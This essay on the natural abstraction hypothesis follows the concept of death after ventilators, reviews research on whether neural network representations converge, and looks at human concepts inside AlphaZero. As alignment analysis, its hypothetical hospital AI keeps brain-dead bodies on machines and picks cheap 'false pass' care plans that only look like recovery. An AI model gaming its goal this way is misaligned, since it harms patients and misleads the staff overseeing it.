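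Finally, the critic observes that a gas moves towards equilibrium only because the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The energy of a gas therefore summarises its future only in a universe with a suitable past. This is correct, and it does not undermine the example in our universe. But it shows that a concept is natural for a certain range of situations, and a capable agent can alter that range.

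### How ventilators divided death

Mediation and redundancy both depend on how often each combination of observations occurs. If those frequencies change, a concept can stop being natural even though everyone's theory is as good as before. For example, "the temperature of the water" could stop being a natural concept if a pump kept hot water at the top of the tank.

This happened to the concept of death. For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and brain function ended at nearly the same time. If the heart stopped, the brain failed within minutes. If the brain failed, breathing stopped and the heart soon ran out of oxygen. A doctor who knew that one of the three had ended for good could infer the same of the other two, so "dead" was close to redundant over them.

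Mechanical ventilators came into wide use after the polio epidemics of the early 1950s. A ventilator can keep oxygen flowing after the brain has permanently stopped working, and the heart, which generates its own beat, keeps beating. Suppose that before ventilators one beating heart in 100,000 belonged to a body without brain function, and that afterwards, in an intensive care unit, one in 20 did. Knowing that a patient's heart is beating would then leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty about brain function, up from about 0.0002 bits. This increase would occur even if doctors learned nothing new about hearts or brains.

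In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. Its report listed tests, including the absence of reflexes and of breathing without a ventilator, and asked doctors to repeat them after 24 hours. The report argued for changing the definition because maintaining such patients burdened families and hospitals, and because the old definition caused controversy over taking organs for transplant. The tests could show which state a body was in, but the committee had to argue for calling that state death, and lawmakers had to decide whether to do so.

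Legal definitions of death vary from place to place. In the United States, the model law of 1981 accepts either the irreversible end of circulation and breathing or the irreversible end of all functions of the entire brain. British doctors use the death of the brain stem as their criterion. New Jersey lets families reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018, and the two states issued death certificates more than four years apart.

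A defender of natural abstractions can answer that the concept split cleanly into two. Many independent signs indicate permanent loss of circulation, and many indicate permanent loss of brain function, so capable learners would probably acquire both concepts. This seems right, but the ward still has the jade collector's problem, because the word "alive" in the system's goal could have come to mean either one.

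Suppose a hospital tells its system to keep patients alive, and training has attached that goal to circulation. The system can order equipment and assign staff, so it could reliably prevent deaths by connecting every dying patient to a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood. Recorded deaths would fall almost to zero while the ward filled with bodies whose brains had stopped functioning. These cases had made up one in 20 of the patients with beating hearts, but the system's pursuit of its goal would make them the usual case. Doctors in the 1950s also faced borderline cases, but at a pace set by other people's inventions.

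Permanent sedation is a different problem. A sedated patient is alive by every definition, so a system that sedated everyone for safety would have understood "alive" correctly. The failure would be in the hospital's goal, which left out most of what the hospital wanted for its patients.

### What a wide search does to a small mismatch

Even without new machines, a system that compares many plans can reach situations that its training almost never included. Suppose the ward system looks for the cheapest care plan that leaves a patient well. Its version of "well" and the doctors' version disagree on one plan in 10,000, equally often in each direction, and half of all plans pass. Knowing the system's verdict on a plan then leaves, on average, about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the doctors' verdict. By this average measure, which the theorems on natural latents use, the two concepts are almost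 the same.

If the system considers 100,000 independent plans, the chance that the two versions agree on all of them is 0.9999 to the power 100,000, or about 0.005%. On average, they disagree on ten.

The system may come across such a plan without choosing it. About five of the ten will be *false passes*, plans that the system counts as leaving the patient well but the doctors do not. If false passes cost as much as other plans, the cheapest plan will be a false pass in only one of every 10,000 searches. They become dangerous when they tend to be cheaper than other plans, which is likely whenever they leave out the expensive part. For example, making a patient well takes weeks of nursing, and producing the signs of recovery may take less.

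For example, suppose genuine plans take between 100 and 200 hours of nursing and false passes take between 20 and 120, with both spread evenly over their ranges. Then four in five false passes take fewer hours than any genuine plan.

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting any disagreement | Chance of choosing a false pass if costs are alike | Chance of choosing a false pass if they are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
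| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% | 98% |

The system's concept is the same in every row. A system that compared 100 plans could pass a year of inspections, but the same system with a thousand times the computing power would go wrong on nearly every patient.

Real plans are rarely independent because many are small variations on each other, so 100,000 of them may give far fewer separate chances of a false pass. But a skilled planner doesn't draw plans at random, and one that has learned where to find plans that need few resources may find the false passes after looking at very few plans. An opponent can also search for them, as human players did when they beat superhuman Go programs by steering games into rare positions.

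### Does safety need an exact match?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that worries about inexact concepts often assume too demanding a target. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that today's training methods will produce systems whose alien motives will be fatal. He grants that if a system pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal with enough power, the resulting world might be nearly worthless to people. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks refusing actions requires much less precise concepts than steering the whole future.

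Suppose one AI system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in certain strange cases. If the first system is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be safe too, provided the two concepts agree on the cases it actually faces. Similarly, two honest friends may disagree about a bizarre hypothetical, but that is little reason to expect either of them to lie at work. Carlsmith compares applying such a concept to recognising photographs of cats, which image classifiers do reliably even though they make some mistakes that no person would. Producing the most catlike image possible would need a far more exact concept. He adds that an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action.

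The difficulty comes from the other grounds on which a system chooses among the plans that the concept allows. In the calculation about the ward, the system used "well" only to rule plans out, as Carlsmith suggests, and then minimised the cost of whatever remained. That was enough to lead it to a plan that was acceptable under one version of "well" but not the other. Carlsmith discusses this danger as the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, the plan closest to a forbidden one that the rule fails to catch. A change of ontology can cause the same problem, for instance if a system's concept of lying no longer fits the terms in which it now thinks. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that small errors are a serious problem when an exact concept has to hold back some other optimisation.

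He hopes that a broad motive such as following instructions will work better than a single rule. If the system seeks savings only because it was told to, then in strange situations where that motive weakens, its drive to save should weaken too, and the system would become less useful before it became dangerous. This may work when the motive weakens, but it doesn't help with a false pass, which completely fits the system's version of the instruction, so neither the motive nor the drive to save weakens.

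Carlsmith's claim that most mismatches would not be catastrophes is better supported. If one false pass in 1,000 were catastrophic, the widest search in the table would choose a catastrophe about once in 1,000 tries, unless catastrophic plans also tended to be the cheapest. Whether they do depends on the task, because more control over money and machines helps with almost any sweeping long-term goal but hardly at all with planning next week's shifts.

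He also expects developers to limit what a system can do, especially at intermediate levels of capability, and to retest it after each capability increase before giving it dangerous options. The upper rows of the table support this approach, since a system with few options seldom encounters the gap. They also suggest why he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than people, and why he wants early AI systems to help find an alternative.

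Natural concepts allow one more safeguard. The signs of being alive normally occur together, so a plan that separates them can be recognised as one the concept was not made for. The ward system could set aside any plan it expects to leave a patient with a heartbeat but no brain function, and ask the staff about it. If this check caught 99 of every 100 false passes, the chance of choosing one among 100,000 plans would fall from 98% to about 4%. Searching 100 times as many plans would raise it back to 98%.

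## Do AI models converge on the same representations as they grow?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a more capable AI system should have largely the same concepts as the one it replaces. Researchers can test part of this prediction on existing neural networks, which come in many sizes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing whole networks. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers try to transfer particular concepts from one network to another.

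### How to compare two networks

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *representation* of that input. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same items and compare the relations between the items' representations, such as "cat" being close to "kitten" and far from "truck". They don't compare the lists number by number because the lists may differ in length. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) also explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that even two runs of the same algorithm on the same data give "cat" different numbers, because each run starts from random values. The two runs still share the relations between items.

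Suppose that two very small networks each represent a picture by a single number:

| Picture | Oak | Birch | Cat | Dog | Van | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

One way to compare them is *nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each picture, a researcher lists the *k* closest pictures in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. With *k* = 1, the lists match for all six pictures, so the overlap is 1.

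Global scores use all the distances at once. The most common is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. It equals 1 when the two networks arrange the items identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and is near 0 when the arrangements have little in common. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two rows, which is about 0.25 here. The networks group the same pictures together but place the groups differently. The opposite happens when two networks both put trees far from vehicles but arrange the individual trees differently.

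### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures, text or other data. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

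The best-known experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Vision networks processed the pictures, and language models processed the captions. For each pairing of a vision network with a language model, the researchers measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network overlapped with its ten nearest in the other. They did this for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, although they had learned only from text.

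The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, followed the same procedure with the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got a score of 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. On average, only one or two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption.

Huh and colleagues offered three explanations for the trend. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, so two large networks should have more similar representations than two small ones. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency grows with size. The last two explanations predict that agreement increases as networks get larger. Wentworth's argument from limited memory suggests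 the opposite, since a larger network has less need to summarise.

### Scores that rise with size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher without having more in common.

One reason is width, the number of values in each representation. If two unrelated networks describe each item with many values, their arrangements will resemble each other to some extent by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that two networks get when someone pairs their items at random:

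average CKA by chance = √(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary. With 1,024 items, the chance score is about 0.10 if both networks have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.39 if both have 400. The chance overlap of ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at any network width.

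The other reason is depth. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144, even if every score is noise.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one network's items, so that each picture goes with an unrelated caption, and repeat the calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and take the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold. They then rescale the scores so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

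Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of networks, formed from 17 vision networks and 12 language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items for every pair. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Video networks gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

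Shi and colleagues doubt that calibration has settled the matter for CKA. The calibrated threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair where the networks really agree. A larger model with one very spread-out layer can therefore lose most of its score. The table shows the correlation (from −1 to 1) between CKA and model size in four families of language model, averaged over the vision networks.

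| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the last one, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. But at the middle layer, switching to another standard way of preparing the data changed the BLOOMZ trend from 0.70 to −1.00 in CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 in neighbour overlap. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on only three sizes each, so they could easily be due to chance. It is still unclear whether the overall arrangement of representations converges as models grow, and even the better-supported result about neighbours depends on how researchers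 process the data.

### How fine is the agreement?

In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with it because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car, so the two don't match even though both are reasonable.

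The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the link between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models was weaker in a collection of a million items. Even in the original collection, agreement levelled off for recent language models, which matters because the other comparisons mostly used language models from 2022 and 2023.

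The overlap remains stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, always covering the nearest 1%. Shi and colleagues confirmed this on collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs. When the number of neighbours stayed at ten as the collection grew, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values lost almost no agreement, and pairs of vision networks lost less than the vision-language pairs. So fine-grained agreement between networks is possible, but the vision and language models did not reach it.

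Two networks can have low overlap in a huge collection and still draw a concept's boundary in the same place. Similarly, two doctors can agree on which patients are alive but disagree about which ten of 15 million patients are most like a given one. High overlap in a small collection doesn't guarantee that the boundaries match. On the hospital ward, a disagreement about one plan in 10,000 was enough to mislead a system that searched widely, and comparing the nearest 1% would not detect it.

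### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the items with the set of links that has the smallest total length, called a *minimum spanning tree*. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. For the six pictures, each tree has five links. The trees share three of them (oak–birch, cat–dog and van–lorry) but connect these pairs differently, so the score is 3/5.

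On the same 204 pairs of models, this tree score was always above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. In one version, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, and the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. In a version ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

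Their evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, the three shared links are exactly the nearest-neighbour links. Across 136 real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but it is unclear whether this agreement increases with model size.

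The distinction between links and distances probably matters for goals. Following a rule such as "keep the patients alive" only requires sorting patients into the right groups, which depends mostly on which cases belong together. A goal such as "make the patients as healthy as possible" also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. If models agree on groups but not on distances, the second kind of goal is less likely to keep its meaning in a new model.

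None of these scores can show what a representation is about. Suppose two networks each have an internal variable that responds both to patients who are well and to sedated patients who only look well. Philosophers call the question of whether the variable represents "well" or "looks well" the disjunction problem. Even a perfect match between the networks would not settle this question, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that methods based on how representations vary together can't resolve it.

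### Carrying a concept from one model to another

An auditor needs to know whether a particular concept survives in the new model and what it looks like there. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. In each of three model families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2), they trained a simple map between a smaller and a larger language model. The map multiplies the activity at a layer of one model by a matrix and adds a constant, so that the result resembles the activity at a layer of the other.

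To test the map, they ran text through the early layers of the small model, used the map to translate the resulting activity, and had the large model finish the prediction. On the standard measure of prediction error, GPT-2 small scores 3.07 and GPT-2 medium scores 2.77. The combination scored 3.08, about as good as the small model alone. For Gemma 2, the combination scored 3.28, worse than either the small model (2.52) or the large one (2.36) alone. A simple translation therefore preserved most of the information needed for prediction in GPT-2 but lost a good deal of it in Gemma 2.

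Particular concepts fared better in some cases:

| What the researchers moved | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that detect a property of a text, on eight yes-or-no tasks | Pythia, 70 to 160 million parameters | Similar accuracy to classifiers trained on the larger model |
| Directions that make a model reply in a particular language | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | Worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others |
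| Directions that make a model follow formatting instructions | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | Weaker than for languages |

Classifiers trained on the small model worked on the larger one once the map had translated the larger model's activity, which is close to what the auditor would like to do. The results for languages are less reassuring. They tended to be either near-complete successes or near-complete failures, and more common languages tended to do better.

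Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of concept transfer between models, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a feature as structural if it was active for every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while some semantic features transferred very well and others very badly.

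The researchers suggest that larger models use their extra capacity mainly for more specific meanings. If so, a goal that refers to an everyday concept is among the most likely to face the problem of the altruist's "soul", which could be refined in several ways. A feature can also acquire a new role. In GPT-2 small, one feature suppressed a component that looks back at earlier words. When moved to GPT-2 medium, the feature still suppressed such a component, but it also activated another.

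The models in each of these pairs shared their training data and tokenizer, which makes transfer easier. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activity of four models from different developers (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) into a common space and trained one sparse autoencoder on all four. Its 32,768 features left 13 to 15% of the variation in that space unexplained for those models, and 11% for OLMo, which was not among the four. This is good evidence that one set of features can describe several models. However, the figures don't count anything lost in translating each model into the common space, and the paper's examples were chosen from features on which the models agreed strongly.

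Models that represent an input in similar ways may still do different things with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that small models using sparse autoencoder features effectively predicted the actions of larger ones, which could be useful for oversight even if the two models' concepts differ.

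A concept can also shift inside a single network while it trains. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied whether a network uses the same direction for "square rather than circle" among red shapes as among blue ones. In a network trained on pictures of coloured objects, the match between the two directions did not improve steadily, and it levelled off well below perfect. A classifier trained only on red shapes makes more mistakes on blue ones when the match is worse. An auditor who trained her test on ordinary patients would face the same problem with unusual ones. Because the match changes during training, a test that worked early might also need repeating later.

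None of these experiments tracks the boundary of one concept across a series of increasingly capable models. Chen and colleagues compared two sizes at a time and reported average accuracy, which can stay the same even when the models classify rare cases differently. A more direct experiment would take a concept such as "alive", collect hundreds of borderline cases, and record how each model in a series classifies them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the models should agree more closely on the clear cases as they improve, and the boundary through the difficult ones should move little or split in ways that different models share.

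### Is it the world or the data?

Even if models do converge, it may be because they learn from the same material. Language models are trained on overlapping collections of human writing, and vision networks are trained on photographs that people chose to take. Because people produced both the writing and the photographs, a language model and a vision network are less independent than they seem.

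Ramidi and Scharp separate two claims that the Platonic hypothesis combines. They accept the first, that independently trained systems organise their representations in similar ways. They cite experiments by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched pictures to words using only the relations within each set, with no paired examples. The matching was up to 100% correct in a small test with ten categories. A larger version classified 51.1% of pictures correctly in a standard collection, where guessing would get 10%. Ramidi and Scharp reject the second claim, that the shared organisation captures a fundamental level of reality. They think the similarity might come from the algorithms that produce representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth.

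To separate these explanations, researchers need to vary the data. In an early example from 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found a few simple features, such as edge and curve detectors, both in vision networks trained on ImageNet, which is mostly pictures of objects, and in networks trained on pictures of places. But edges are useful for almost any photograph, so this is weak evidence about concepts such as "tree". Both collections also consist of pictures taken by people.

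Defenders can reply that narrow datasets are the wrong test, because the hypothesis concerns systems that learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. Critics answer that people also chose what to record in those data and at what scale. A fairer test might be to train one system mostly on data at a scale people never experience directly, then check whether it still learns everyday concepts when it needs them to predict something.

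Networks trained on shared data may still not learn the same representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. With plain training, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours or distances to within the researchers' tolerance, however many examples they saw. With a standard penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Among more realistic image networks given 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Still, a successor's concepts may depend on how developers train it as well as on its training data.

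The objection about data is stronger against the general hypothesis than against its use for today's systems. If developers train each successor on much the same human data, a concept could persist because of that data, and a goal defined by the concept would keep its meaning just as well. The goal would be less likely to keep its meaning if a system learned increasingly from its own experiments or from data produced by other AI systems. Under those conditions, a system is also most likely to find better concepts than people have.

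## Do AI concepts match human concepts?

If every AI model had the same concept of a healthy patient but doctors had a different one, the models' agreement would not protect patients. A medical AI's concept has to match the doctors' at the start and still match after the system becomes better at medicine than they are. Researchers have compared AI models with people on everyday things such as birds and furniture. For systems that surpass people, the closest evidence comes from board games, where programs have been stronger than the best human players for years.

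### Robins, bats and furniture

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical various things were of their categories. They considered robins typical birds and oranges typical fruit, but squash a poor example of a fruit. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg later found that such categories have fuzzy edges. People are sure that a dress is clothing but much less sure about a sticking plaster.

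In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized these old results, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models. They used a standard algorithm to sort each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people had used. They then compared the two sortings using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 when two sortings agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they are identical. The models averaged about 0.45 at their input layer and about 0.55 at their best layer. Every model scored above chance, so the models share a good part of the human category boundaries, but the match is far from perfect.

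Larger models did not match people better. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two still older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best scores of modern models. OLMo, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, reached about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and then improved slowly. Models seem to learn what these categories depend on early in training and with little compute, from the way people use words.

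The models matched people less well on typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is. The researchers measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the order with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that sorted items best into categories were worse than the input layer at ranking items by typicality within them.

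The weak correlations don't show that the models would call a penguin a more typical bird than a robin if asked. Shani and colleagues compared the models' internal representations rather than their answers, and the distance between "robin" and "bird" may reflect how writers use the two words as much as what the model knows about birds. They also had to leave out commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal representations are not public. Even an atypical bird such as a penguin is fully a bird. Like disagreements about distance, the weak correlations therefore matter mainly for goals that depend on matters of degree.

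The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. It scores a set of categories by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. The first is the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to, which is 1 bit for eight animals in two groups of four and 2 bits for four pairs. The second is the average distance between the items' representations and the centre of their group. The models' groups always got a lower total than the human categories. But the researchers measured the distances in each model's own representation, and the algorithm that formed the models' groups works by making those distances small. People formed their categories without reference to that representation, so the human categories had little chance of scoring better. A fairer comparison would also score both sets of categories by distances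 taken from people's judgements of similarity.

### What colour is an apple?

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower part of a concept, its colour, but with a clearer standard for what counts as a match. It uses the board game Hues and Cues, in which players link a word to one of 480 coloured squares. The researchers put the game online, collected answers from 325 people and excluded nine who reported colour blindness. Each person saw 15 words from a list of 100, and every word received at least 20 answers. The researchers also tested 162 *contrastive vision-language models* on the same list. These models learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar representations. A model's answer was the square whose representation was closest to the word's.

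For each word, the researchers drew an ellipse that should contain 95% of people's choices, and a model failed if its choice fell outside. People also disagree with each other, so the researchers tested each person the same way against everyone else. The table compares the failure rates. The column for models is an average over all 162 models, calculated from the study's results for six model families.

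| Kind of word | People | Models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 13% | 11% | −2 |
| Minerals | 15% | 13% | −2 |
| Animals | 16% | 20% | +4 |
| Subjective | 19% | 25% | +6 |
| Pop culture | 20% | 27% | +7 |
| Food | 11% | 20% | +9 |
| Environment | 16% | 27% | +11 |

The paper is weak evidence for a general split between concrete and abstract concepts, although the models clearly succeed on plants and minerals. It concludes that the models come close to people on concrete things such as food, animals and plants, and diverge from them on subjective and cultural words. The raw failure rates fit this fairly well, but once people's own disagreement is subtracted, the models do worse on food than on either subjective or cultural words. On a stricter test, which compares the average position of a model's five closest squares with the average human answer, the six model families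 failed on 44 to 64% of food words and 43 to 53% of subjective ones.

The individual mistakes are more informative. People chose red for "apple" and green for "toad", but the models' most frequent answer for both words was the same greyish blue square. To find out why, the researchers gave the models 16 inputs with no colour at all, such as "the", "Glimborp" and strings of random characters. Of the 162 models, 45 mostly chose that greyish blue square and another 44 mostly chose some other colour. Models that default to blue will seem to understand "winter". An auditor who tested only the words a model gets right could not distinguish a default answer from understanding, so she would also need to test the model on meaningless words.

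Some of the human answers also depend on where people live. Most participants spoke Spanish, and they chose yellow for "tractor", which the researchers attribute to a popular song about a yellow tractor. They chose purple for "feminism", the colour of the movement in Spain, while the models chose pink. In such cases, a model trained on captions from elsewhere may match some people and not others. The study covers only colour and one type of model. A model could be wrong about the colour people associate with toads and still recognise toads in photographs.

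### Human chess concepts in a program that never saw a human game

Some of the models' agreement with people may come from training on human data. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. It became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses the network to look ahead.

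In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network. They started with concepts that can be written as short programs, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how safe the king is. Many came from an older version of Stockfish that used rules written by people, and they wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's activity at one layer, using 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested how well it predicted the concept in new positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

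The board already contains all the information about the bishops, so a network cannot add any. It can, however, put that information into a form that a simple sum can extract, and the theorems on natural latents don't cover this step. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board, on an untrained network and on the network during about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and stayed level in the later ones. AlphaZero found many human concepts by itself, but it reached them by a different route. At first it tried different openings from those in early human play, and it explored a greater variety of moves.

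Chris Olah has suggested that a model's concepts become easier for people to recognise as it approaches human ability, and harder again once it surpasses that level. Two chess concepts in AlphaZero followed this pattern. The match with Stockfish's score for threats rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. In the later layers, the match with Stockfish's score for *material*, the total value of the pieces each side has left, also rose and then fell. Material is a means to winning, and the match probably fell because beginners count pieces as a good guide to who will win, whereas a very strong player knows when it isn't.

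The other result concerns the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score. In the 12 positions where the probe overrated White most compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen on the next move. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands. The network seems to have taken the coming capture into account, so the probe's "error" came from a better estimate of the position. A mismatch with a human concept can therefore mean that the system has understood more rather than less, and an accuracy score doesn't show which is the case.

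Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a sharper decline in a different kind of program, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85% accurate in early layers but usually only 50 to 65% accurate (50% is chance) by layer 15 of 18. They describe the deeper layers as alien. A simpler explanation is that by then the network is choosing a move and no longer has to keep the concept in a form the probes can read. Their probes were also trained on far fewer examples than those of McGrath and colleagues, which makes low scores harder to interpret.

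They also tested the concepts on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The principles of play stay the same, but memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, and probes fitted to ordinary chess lost 1 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on them, about 8 on average. This is less than the 10 to 20% given in the paper's summary. The model's play fell from grandmaster level to something closer to an amateur's, a much larger decline than in the probes' accuracy.

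### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Finding human concepts in a program doesn't show what concepts it has that people lack. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect that people could learn most of those concepts, at least until a system has enough memory to use concepts too large for a human mind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

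They treat a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activity, and look for concepts that explain a plan. In a given position, AlphaZero's search finds a best line of play and several worse ones. If the best line is best because it makes more of some concept, then that concept should be at least as strong along it at every step:

v · z(best line, step t) ≥ v · z(worse line, step t), for every step t

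Here *z* is the network's activity at that step. Among the directions that satisfy all these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few neurons. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they kept only concepts that could be taught. They showed example positions sharing a concept to another AI agent that lacked it, and kept the concept if the agent then improved in similar positions. Second, they kept only concepts containing information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They expected to find new ideas in this information because AlphaZero's games produced a greater variety of activity in two of the network's late layers than grandmasters' games did.

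In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king, and most strong players would capture a pawn there and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best move in chess positions built on concepts found in AlphaZero. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions built on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that all four chose AlphaZero's move more often afterwards, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

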